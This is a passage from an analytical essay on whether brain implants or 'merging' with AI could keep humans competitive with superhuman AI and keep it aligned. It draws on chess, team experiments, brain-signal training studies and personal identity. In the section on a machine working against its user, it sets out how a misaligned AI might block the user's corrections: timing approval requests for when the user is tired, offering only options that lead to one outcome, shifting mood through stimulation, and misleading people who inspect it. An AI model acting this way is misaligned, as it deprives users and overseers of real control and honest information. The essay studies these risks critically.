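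Better AI would also make a joined person more capable, since the AI is half of the pair. If the pair's ability is the machine's ability multiplied by a human factor, the pair stays ahead of the machine alone only while that factor is above one, and niplav expects that not to last. The AI is the bottleneck while it is weaker than the person, but once it is stronger at most parts of the task, the person becomes the bottleneck, partly because the machine has to translate increasingly alien ideas into terms a human can follow. The pair would still outperform an unaided person, but it could lose to AI systems working alone.

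### Kitamura's three stages

Kitamura (2025) gives a more formal version in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. A brain organoid is a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which surgeons might one day add to a person's own brain. In the model, a natural brain has a processing capacity of Φ_H, a brain with an interface has Φ_H + ΔΦ′, and one with an organoid has Φ_H + ΔΦ. A hybrid has Φ_H + Δφ + Δφ′, with smaller contributions from an organoid and an interface. Kitamura assumes that, with good enough engineering, all these additions can grow without limit.

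On raw capacity, then, a person with an interface could match any AI. The limit comes from a separate assumption about consent: any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's own brain. Kitamura writes the amount of such processing as

I = g(Φ_H, I_flow)

where I_flow is the information that passes between brain and machine, and g increases with both quantities. The brain has to handle everything that passes, so I_flow cannot exceed Φ_H. It follows that

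I ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the machine. A better computer therefore cannot increase how much the person can authentically agree to.

Kitamura then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, as Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0)eᵏᵗ. In the first stage, AI is below Φ_H and nobody needs augmentation. The second stage begins when AI reaches Φ_H, and people can keep up with an interface, an organoid or both. The third begins when AI passes the maximum that an interface can provide, after which only people with organoids can compete. If that maximum were four times the natural brain's capacity and AI doubled every year, the second stage would last two years. This is the constant-factor argument again, but here consent determines the constant.

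Kitamura shows clearly what follows from the model's assumptions, but he assumes the conclusions people would most want to know. He first says that an interface's processing capacity has no limit, then uses a maximum interface capacity to set the end of the second stage. The only limit he derives is on consent. Past that limit, the machine could keep getting more capable and the pair would still compete, but the person would no longer be validly agreeing to everything the machine did.

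The organoid escapes the limit because Kitamura counts it as part of the user's brain, whereas he counts an implanted chip as an external device. Reversing either classification would reverse the result for that technology, and his equations don't show which classification is right. At any given moment, the hybrid needs less added tissue than an organoid alone for the same capacity, which Kitamura takes to mean less risk to the person's identity. But if consent has to come from the tissue and AI grows exponentially, the tissue must keep growing too. Today's organoids are a few millimetres across, and Kitamura leaves open how fast the technology could develop.

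The assumption about consent is also stricter than ordinary practice. A patient can validly agree to an operation without following each movement of the surgeon's hands. If people may consent to a general plan, the processing they need to do grows much more slowly than the machine's.

### Mixed teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed a form of the game in which each player consults a computer and then chooses the move. He drew the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León in 1998. Eight tournaments from 2005 to 2008 were open to people, programs and human-machine teams, called centaurs. An amateur team won the first one ahead of grandmasters. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently took first place,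 though programs were already stronger than any human.

Even in the years of the freestyle chess tournaments, it was debatable how much better centaurs, or humans playing with computer help, were than programs alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes a comparison of 850 performances from the tournaments with a similar number by programs playing alone, using a much later program to evaluate the moves. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs playing alone.

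In 2017 a program won a major open tournament and the best centaur, a human and computer playing as a team, came third. The change is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any computer. In the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, the winner Jon Edwards won two games and drew 14. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win followed an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win.

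In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards explains how a person could still contribute a few years earlier. He won games with new opening moves whose benefits came too late for the programs of the time to calculate. Against the newer programs, he thought the main hope left was slow manoeuvring with locked pawns. He tried this in the final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is grounds for a draw.

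Chess may exaggerate how little people can add, because two excellent players usually draw and nobody can improve on perfect play. Research and politics have no such limit. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess studies, also argues that as machines improve, the human contribution can move to a different part of the work instead of vanishing. Edwards's contribution moved in this way over his career, but it became smaller with each move.

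A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein helps explain the decline. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, a program that taught itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35 (1 means winning every game). The team scored up to 0.50 with a chess expert as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only to recognise which partner to trust. With an "oracle" manager that could look ahead using the opponent's actual strategy, the team reached 0.80.

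The researchers then made Leela stronger and left Maia unchanged. After the first increase, both realistic managers still improved on Leela alone, but after the next two they did not. The oracle still gained a good deal by choosing Maia's move on rare occasions. A much weaker partner can therefore add something valuable, but only in a few positions, which neither realistic manager could identify. A faster connection between the partners would not have solved this, because the manager already had immediate access to the board.

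### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence outside chess, combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

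The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, a team of the two outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people judged bird photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When the same researchers tested them on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. The fifth premise requires the opposite pattern, since superhuman AI is by definition the stronger partner.

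Those experiments mostly used AI that sorted or predicted things. The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reports results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never test the AI by itself, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate. There is no sign that better AI has improved teams' performance relative to their best member, but the result can't show that it has become worse.

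Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. One clear success is an experiment described in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people decided how much stock to order with advice from a standard formula and a language model. The teams scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements. According to a reanalysis described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, the negative verdict on teams is too pessimistic. People may need practice and feedback before they know when to trust a machine, and many experiments end before participants have had much of either.

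An implant would give its user plenty of practice, but it could make another known problem worse. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* reports that MIT researchers have found that AI advice doesn't improve people's decisions, and can even do harm, if they fail to notice that it repeats what they already know. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis. If they reach the same answer independently, it is about 94 per cent likely to be correct. If the AI only repeats the doctor's own evidence, the answer is still 80 per cent likely to be correct. Tim Urban's account of Musk's plans imagined that an answer from the implanted AI would feel like the user's own idea. The user would then find it very hard to tell whether the AI had reached that answer independently.

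People also accept machines' mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites a study in which recruiters given a better AI examined applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. In all these cases the person made the final decision and was free to disagree with the machine.

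### Research, where AI has begun to outdo experts

Advocates might expect people to keep their advantage longest in research, which has no fixed rules and rewards judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that judgement in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI development. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

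The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt to reach a comparable result, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models on these problems has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, an implant that made an expert ten times as efficient would let them keep pace with AI for only ten months longer. Measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, model performance has doubled about every 14.6 months with no acceleration. At that rate, the same implant would let the expert keep pace for about four years longer.

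The experts kept some advantages. The best of them first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Hiding the scoring rule from two models roughly halved their efficiency, though that test covered only four problems. No entry from the models or the experts contained a truly new idea.

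Jaffe and Sherburn found that the AI beat experts who had to design experiments unaided, but they did not test whether experts working with AI would beat the AI alone. Their study also gave everyone the problem to solve. Choosing which problems deserve attention is a different skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. This test favours people because it treats researchers' preferences as the right answer, so a model would lose a point for choosing a good proposal that the researchers had undervalued.

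### Setting the direction

An advocate can accept all this and reply that people only need to choose the machine's goals, not match its speed. A ship's owner can name the port without steering, and by Gustafson's reasoning a few hours of human direction could guide an enormous amount of machine work. People may also remain better than machines at choosing these goals for some time, if only because what people want is partly up to them.

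The reply is good, but it does not support implants. A goal takes few bits to express, so a person can convey it by voice or keyboard. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for AI advisers that would work out what a person's stated values imply in a particular case, or question the person as Socrates did until they had thought the matter through. Most such proposals include monitoring the user's brain, for instance to warn someone that they are too tired to judge well. An adviser could instead ask how the user had slept, and Erler and Müller note that the idea of an adviser doesn't require brain monitoring.

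An implant might help more with checking that the AI was still doing what it should. niplav suggests that a connected person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice when it began to plan something undesirable. That would be a real use for an implant, but the person would again have to keep up with the AI. If the AI reasons 1,000 times faster than the person, they can follow a thousandth of its reasoning, or twice that with a very good implant. Something else would have to select the passages worth reading, and the person could read those on a screen without an implant.

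The direction given to an AI also has to change when circumstances do. In a slow contest, such as designing a power station, one human decision a week may be enough. In a cyberattack, an opponent's AI could change its aims several times before a person had understood the first move. A person joined to a computer would still respond late, though slightly sooner than one at a desk.

### Decisions reserved for people

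Laws could remove the competition instead. If only a human judge may pass sentence, an AI that could do it faster would have no advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation, and that the sensible comparison is then between people with AI and people without it. On average, people do better with AI, though in some experiments they did worse.

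Such a law protects a person's role only if they have time to perform it. A judge who had to approve 1,000 AI-drafted rulings in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. If each ruling needed half an hour of review, the judge could consider 16 a day, or 32 with an implant that doubled their speed. The court would have to hire more judges or accept that most rulings were signed without proper review. The radiologists in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggest that a hurried signature gives little protection. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'" in research, and proposes assigning authority by demonstrated competence while keeping people accountable.

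That principle would steadily move authority to machines as they improved. A society could reasonably refuse, and accept slower or worse decisions in order to make them itself. But it would have to persuade its rivals to do the same, or be able to withstand the loss. Neither would require implants, since a law could reserve decisions for judges who use AI on a screen. A legislature might even ask whether a judge with an AI implant still counted as human for the purposes of that law.

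### An early advantage for alignment researchers

The remaining reply is that any advantage would be temporary, but even a few years of help from implants might be enough for researchers to solve the alignment problem before AI became uncontrollable. niplav suggests that these researchers might gain instant access to facts, more reliable memory, room for perhaps 11 items in working memory instead of seven, and a way to send a colleague a whole mental model without explaining it.

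A perfect link would save these researchers only the time they spend reading, typing and looking things up. If that were a quarter of their day, their output would rise by a third, because the same work would take three quarters of the time. Researchers working to make AI more powerful would want the same implants, and if both groups sped up equally, the alignment researchers would gain no time relative to the danger. niplav therefore thinks the benefit depends on giving alignment researchers priority, and doubts that funding implants would do as much good as directly funding research into how AI systems work. niplav ended up somewhat more favourable to the idea but still did not find it convincing.

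An alignment researcher can also get much of this help now, without an operation. The model that outdid experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study takes instructions and returns results as text. An implant would justify surgery only if it let a researcher do more with the same model than they could on a screen. A fair trial would give the same problems to the AI alone, to researchers using it on a screen and to researchers using it through an implant. The alignment case for implants holds only if the researchers with implants do much better than those using a screen. The fifth premise also requires them to match the AI alone, and to keep doing so each time a better model comes out.

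## Whether the joined machine would pursue the person's goals

The sixth premise is that the joined system pursues the person's goals. Keeping pace with other AI would do the person little good if the machine in their head had different goals. Musk argues that an AI connected closely enough to a brain would stop being separate from the person, so its goals could no longer differ from theirs.

### The tertiary layer

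Musk pictures the brain as two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, produces drives and emotions such as hunger and fear, while the cortex reasons and plans. Neuroscientists find this division crude, but it is good enough for his argument. An AI reached through an implant would be a third, or "tertiary," layer. He told Wait But Why that it could feel like part of the person: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

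Tim Urban, who wrote the essay, points out that hungry people say "I'm hungry", not that their limbic system is. Someone whose AI solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being undecided. One night Urban was sure that the AI would be him, but the next day he failed to explain this to a friend and went back to imagining an outside system that talked to him.

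As the comparison suggests, an artificial part might come to feel like part of the person, just as people's drives do even though they didn't choose them and can't inspect how they work. But that feeling is poor evidence about whose interests a thought serves. Smokers' cravings feel like their own, although smoking shortens their lives. Urban gives the example of someone eating a ninth sweet in a row because the limbic system still treats sugar as scarce, as it was 50,000 years ago. He also warns that a hacker might use an implant to change someone's vote without their noticing, and the new opinion would feel like their own.

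Musk said the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which makes the AI the cleverer layer and the person's own reasoning the older one. niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system is not a planner that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. People have therefore never had to live with a part of themselves like the one Musk proposes.

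The analogy can be read more favourably. The cortex plans much better than the limbic system, yet it spends a great deal of effort getting the food, sex, company and status that the limbic system drives people toward. Perhaps a superhuman layer would work for the cortex in the same way.

But the reasons the cortex does this don't apply to an AI. The cortex and the limbic system grow from the same genes and die with the same body, and natural selection eliminated brains whose plans consistently worked against survival and reproduction. An AI gets its aims from a company's training, and copies of it can keep running after its user dies.

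Even with this shared history, the cortex often overrules the older drives. People diet, use contraception and take vows of celibacy. Urban looks forward to more of this. In his essay, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf says that implants could one day give people the pleasure of eating chocolate cake while their bodies received something healthier. That would be good for the person, but the limbic system would register a success that hadn't happened. An AI in the same position above the cortex could give people the satisfaction of achieving their goals when they hadn't achieved them.

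Musk also argued that AI linked to the will of many people would produce outcomes they desired, "because it would be a function of their will". But an outcome can be a function of people's will without being what they want. The advertisements someone sees depend closely on their desires, but the advertiser chooses them to sell things. For the link to protect people, the AI would have to be aligned, meaning that it chose outcomes *because* people wanted them.

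### Machines with and without goals

Whether merging could align an AI depends on what the AI was like before anyone connected it. If it was a tool with no goals, which recalled facts, translated or checked calculations only when its user wanted it to, the person's goals would direct the pair. But the danger in the first premise comes from AI systems that do pursue goals, and connecting people to tools would not change those systems. Urban hopes that millions of people with such extensions would keep one another, and any rogue AI, in check. That requires them to keep up with the rogue AI, which is the fifth premise.

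Alternatively, the machine might have goals, in the sense that it chooses between plans and works for long periods without instruction. If those goals already match the person's, somebody has solved the alignment problem for this system, and it would be just as safe without a connection to the brain. If they don't match, the person has given a machine with conflicting goals access to their brain. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, which is what merging was meant to achieve, or if the AI doesn't pursue its goals as far as it can.

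One objection to the argument is that alignment comes in degrees, and a closely connected person could correct the small mistakes a nearly aligned AI might make. That is a reasonable hope, but the person would be supervising the AI, which works only while they can recognise the mistakes and the system accepts the corrections. By the constant-factor argument, an implant would extend that period only a little.

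The AI might instead acquire its goals through the connection. It could start with none and learn what its user wanted from years of exposure to their brain activity, so that merging would itself produce alignment. This would work only if brain signals revealed what people want and training made the AI pursue it. Researchers have begun to test the first condition (see below).

### A machine that works against its user

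If the machine's goals differ from its user's, the user is an obstacle. Suppose the machine has a plan that scores 100 by its own measure, and the user, if they stepped in, would replace it with one that scores 60. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they step in, the machine can expect

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88

Preventing the intervention is worth 12 points, so a system that maximised its score would prevent it whenever doing so lost fewer than 12 points. niplav makes this argument in general terms and expects strong pressure on such systems to remove the human's ability to change the systems' plans.

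The machine could steer the user's decisions without injuring anyone. It could ask for approval when the user was tired, offer three options that all led to the same outcome, or keep the user busy with decisions that didn't matter. The calculation assumes a system that maximises its objective, which real systems may not do. But even a much weaker tendency in the same direction could add up over thousands of decisions.

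A person who uses AI through a screen faces this danger too, but a device that writes to the brain would make it worse. People have some defences against manipulation through speech and text, because humans have always had to deal with deception. niplav notes that nothing comparable prepared the brain for an attack on its neurons. The machine might manipulate a user without inserting a thought, by causing slight calm whenever its preferred plan came up and slight unease at the alternatives. The user would mistake both feelings for their own judgement. Existing stimulators are much closer to shifting moods than to conveying ideas, so this danger could arrive before the benefits of merging.

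*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts that within a decade AI will both read from the brain and write to it. It focuses on treating patients, including with systems that automatically adjust stimulation as a patient's brain moves in and out of an unhealthy state. Clinicians would supervise these devices, which is a safeguard because a doctor whose own brain is not connected to the device can notice that a patient has changed. If everyone merged, no unconnected person would be left to notice such changes.

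A link that only read from the brain would avoid this kind of takeover, as niplav acknowledges, though the machine would still learn a lot about its user's psychology. It might also mislead a user who inspected its workings, for instance by making them look like signs of suffering. It could also do that to someone without an implant. Restricting the link to reading is probably the most effective precaution, but it would rule out merging.

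### AI copilots

People with brain interfaces already share control with AI in simple ways. In September 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a test of AI "copilots" that help users carry out movements. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the design. Four people, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down, wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movements. They steered a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to assigned places on a table.

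One copilot adjusted the cursor's movements, and another used a camera to help with the arm. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the paralysed man controlled the cursor 3.9 times as well with the copilot as without it, and the other participants 2.1 times as well. He finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with help and could not complete it alone.

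Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, quotes one of the researchers on how a copilot works out what the user intends. It combines the decoder's output with the surroundings, the nature of the task and the user's recent movements. In general, a system can weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal | context)

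The first term on the right measures how well the brain signal fits a goal, and the second measures how likely that goal is in the circumstances. Suppose a user is reaching for either a cup of coffee or a cup of water. The signal fits coffee twice as well as water, but the user has chosen water nine times out of ten. Coffee scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and water scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the system gives water a probability of 82 per cent and moves the arm towards it.

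A system that combined a noisy brain signal with predictions based on the user's habits would be right more often than one using the signal alone, but it would tend to err when the user wanted something unusual. If it brought water to a user who wanted coffee, then counted that delivery as further evidence that the user prefers water, coffee would become harder to get each time. Language models in speech decoders are similarly biased toward expected sentences. A joined system that predicted its user's wishes could therefore keep acting on old preferences after the user's wishes had changed.

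The improvement in performance in the Los Angeles study measures the user and the copilot together, so it doesn't show how much of each action came from the user. Choosing one of the eight targets took three bits of information. Unless the copilot had information about which target came next, those bits must have come from the participant, because guessing would have been right only an eighth of the time. The machine could have done much of the steering after that choice. Eduardo Fernández, who led the Spanish study of visual implants, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Once a system has identified the goal, he says, the movements that follow are often stereotyped, and a machine can help with them without taking control away from the user.

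That is a fair description of reaching for a block, and it gives the sixth premise some support, because the machine did most of what the man could not do and the result was still the one he wanted. But there were only a few possible goals, all of them in view, and he could see at once if the arm went to the wrong place. The copilot was also a tool built to help with two tasks. Fernández adds that the study had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life.

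Users of other systems have disliked losing control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control, even though highly automated systems could outperform direct control by brain signals. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) say in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* that heavy automation reduces users' sense of empowerment. Their system lets people work with robots in a shared kitchen at three levels of automation: assisted steering, shared control and full automation.

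These preferences are a useful protection, because people who notice that a machine has taken over can take control back. The seamless connection Musk wants would weaken this protection, because if the AI felt like part of its user, people would find it harder to tell how much they were still deciding for themselves.

Authorship is more in question when a person uses an implant to write than when they use it to control movement. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Elon Stan* that Smith uses Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. Smith says, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

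That is a reasonable position for someone who reads each reply before sending it, but the amount he contributes could become very small. A 30-word reply contains about 150 bits by Shannon's estimate. A user who picked one of three finished drafts would supply 1.6 bits, about one per cent of the total. That choice may settle the most important thing, such as whether to accept an invitation, but it could not add anything the user would have written that all three drafts left out. A biased chatbot could influence thousands of such conversations even though every user had approved each message.

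### Brain data as a rating

A more modest proposal is to train separate AI systems on brain recordings. The recordings could serve as a richer signal of approval, as examples of thinking to imitate, or as evidence of what people value. This approach avoids the risks of writing to the brain.

Researchers have made the most progress on detecting approval from brain activity. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten healthy people 130 AI-generated images each, with their prompts. The participants pressed a button to record whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted the answer with 80.7 per cent accuracy, using the two seconds of EEG ending just before each press. The team then built a loop in which a "dissatisfied" signal made a language model rewrite the prompt and an image generator generate a new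 image.

If both kinds of mistake were equally common, and people were satisfied half the time, each decoded answer carried

1 + 0.807 log₂ 0.807 + 0.193 log₂ 0.193 ≈ 0.29 bits

Pressing the button conveyed one full bit, more than three times as much information as the EEG provided for these participants, though the EEG might help someone who cannot press a button. The researchers also discarded trials in which people changed their answer on a second look, because mixed feelings produce weaker signals. Those are the cases in which a record of someone's reactions might reveal more than a yes or no.

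The loop also left the AI models unchanged. It redrew an image when the viewer seemed unhappy, but the generator would have made the same mistake for the next person.

Experiments with simulated robots have gone further by using brain signals in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used the same EEG response to mistakes that helped the memristor decoder adapt. A decoder estimated the probability that the brain had registered an error, and the robot received one minus that probability as a reward, so an 80 per cent chance of an error earned 0.2. Kim combined this with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

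The robot arm, which had to carry a can past four obstacles, learned about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward, even though some of the decoders were barely better than chance. Training can evidently tolerate a very noisy signal. But the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Replaying their recordings could show that error signals are usable, though not that the arm had learned to do what those people would have wanted.

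### Tying signals to meanings

To use brain signals as ratings, researchers have to tie them to something they can observe. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) shone infrared light through the foreheads of 25 people to track blood flow in the front of the brain as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. Decoders then estimated from the blood flow how well the game or robot was doing. They averaged 67 per cent with two categories of performance and 46 per cent with three, on a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. They worked considerably better after some calibration on the individual.

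A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in place. The brain signal clearly helped when it was used to adjust the robot's estimates of how well each action would turn out in the long run, but it did little or nothing when added to the reward. It also stopped helping once the robot succeeded more than about a fifth of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, brain signals would be most useful to weak systems, while premise six concerns very strong ones.

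The researchers labelled the robot's actions as good or bad by comparing them with those of programs that already did the task nearly perfectly. They acknowledge a deeper problem with this method, which is that it assumes the participants would have agreed with the labels. Someone who preferred a slower, gentler robot might have reacted badly to an efficient movement, and the researchers would still have labelled that reaction as approval. The decoder therefore learned which brain activity accompanied success by the programs' standard, which the researchers could apply without any brain data.

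Zhang and colleagues used a better way to label the recordings, which was to ask people what they thought. But a decoder trained to reproduce people's answers can at best match them. To go beyond the answers, it would have to detect something people felt but did not report, and researchers would need another way to check that it had. They could test whether the brain signal predicted what people thought a month later better than their original rating did. If it did, researchers would have good reason to trust the signal.

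*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) sensibly proposes that brain data should be most valuable for the parts of human thinking that ordinary training data fails to capture. Developers can collect simple approval from millions of button clicks, so hesitation, confusion and half-noticed discomfort are better candidates for brain recording.

### Imitating thought and learning values

An AI that imitated brain activity might be easier to predict, but the evidence on moral judgement is discouraging so far. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained language models on brain scans of people judging whether actions were wrong. Models trained on the scans did no better on moral questions than models trained on the questions alone. The scans also did little to make the models more brain-like. In the model that resembled the scans most closely,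 the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both scans and questions. The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers blamed a shortage of data, so larger experiments might do better.

The word "alignment" can cause confusion here. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), "brain alignment" means a resemblance between a model's internal activity and recordings of people's brains. The researchers trained one model toward such recordings and another away from them to see how this affected the models' language ability. A model could resemble a human brain in this sense and still have bad aims, as some humans do.

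The most detailed proposal for learning values comes from Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, who works for a neurotechnology company. Developers commonly train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Donoso would add a brain signal, so that training maximised the average of

r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is a request and y is the model's answer. The term r is the rating people would be expected to give, and B is activity in brain regions that respond to reward and value. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The numbers α and β are the weights on the brain signal and the penalty.

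Suppose an accurate but unwelcome answer has a rating of 6 and a brain signal of −1, while a flattering one has a rating of 5 and a signal of 2. Ignoring the penalty, the accurate answer scores higher, 6 to 5, if α is zero. If α is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 6 to 5.5. The raters knew the accurate answer was better and rated it higher, but adding the brain signal let their pleasure outweigh their judgement. Donoso proposes other uses of brain data that avoid this problem, such as giving less weight to ratings from people whose brain activity suggests they were unsure. He intends brain data to supplement ratings, and presents the formula as an illustration, not a tested method.

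The problem with the flattering answer is that brains contain desires their owners reject, as with Urban's ninth sweet. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recognises this and suggests that researchers could infer the brain's reward functions, build the useful ones into AI and leave out drives such as aggression and the pursuit of power. But brain recordings can't settle which drives to leave out. People would have to discuss that and reach a view, as they do about other moral questions.

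It is also uncertain whether the brain contains a list of values. niplav doubts that the brain separates what people ultimately want from what they want as a means to it. Someone may respond strongly to the prospect of a pay rise, but the response doesn't show whether they want security, status or a house with a garden, and they may not know themselves.

Even a complete account of a person's values would solve only part of the problem. A reply in the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that getting an AI to aim at any chosen goal is harder than getting it to understand human values. An AI that understood its user perfectly could use that knowledge to help or manipulate them, and more brain data would make it better at both.

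## Whether the person would survive the merger

The seventh premise is that whoever thinks and decides after the merger is the same person who chose it. Even a machine that faithfully pursued its user's goals would not help someone whose life had ended in the merger. The surgery could kill the patient, but it could also go perfectly and still leave a different person in charge.

### Adding, replacing and copying

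Merging could mean adding to a brain, replacing parts of it or copying it. Musk's tertiary layer and Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex are additions, because they connect something new to a brain that stays as it is. An implant like Arbaugh's adds so little that nobody doubts he is still himself. Memristor circuits that took over the work of brain tissue would be replacements. Uploading, the version Altman called full-on crazy, usually means copying, in which a machine records how a brain is organised and recreates it in a computer.

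A merger that begins by adding computers to the brain may end by replacing the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a longer paper on runaway machine intelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". This follows from the problem with the fifth premise, because if the brain is the slow part of the joined system, anyone determined to keep pace has a reason to replace it.

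### What makes someone the same person

Derek Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* distinguishes a change in someone's character from the end of their existence. When people say that a woman is "not the same person" since her accident, they mean that her character has changed, but she still exists. Similarly, a white billiard ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball, which philosophers call numerical identity. Someone considering a merger first needs to know whether it would preserve their numerical identity, because they could survive a change in character but not replacement by someone else.

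Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century think that survival depends on psychological continuity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. In the simplest version, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she remembers the earlier one's experiences, but this leads to a contradiction. Suppose an old woman remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the old woman has forgotten the fine. By the memory test, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student. To avoid this, philosophers distinguish connection from continuity. A later person is *connected* to an earlier one if her mental states exist in large part because of the earlier person's, and *continuous* with her if a series of such connections links them.

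A chain of continuity can branch, however. If surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, both recipients would be continuous with him, but he couldn't be both of them. The usual solution is that a person survives only if the chain doesn't branch. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows how odd this is if a computer copy counts as a continuation. Martians could end Olson's existence mid-sentence by secretly scanning his brain, without disturbing a single cell, and building a copy.

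Olson believes that people are material things, and most likely living animals. An animal can replace all its matter over the years through eating and breathing, but it can't lose all of it at once. A scan sends information to a computer and leaves the animal where it is. This bodily view has an awkward consequence for brain transplants. If surgeons moved one person's brain into another's head, the view implies that the brain's owner would stay behind with an empty skull, whereas most people would expect the owner to wake up in the new body.

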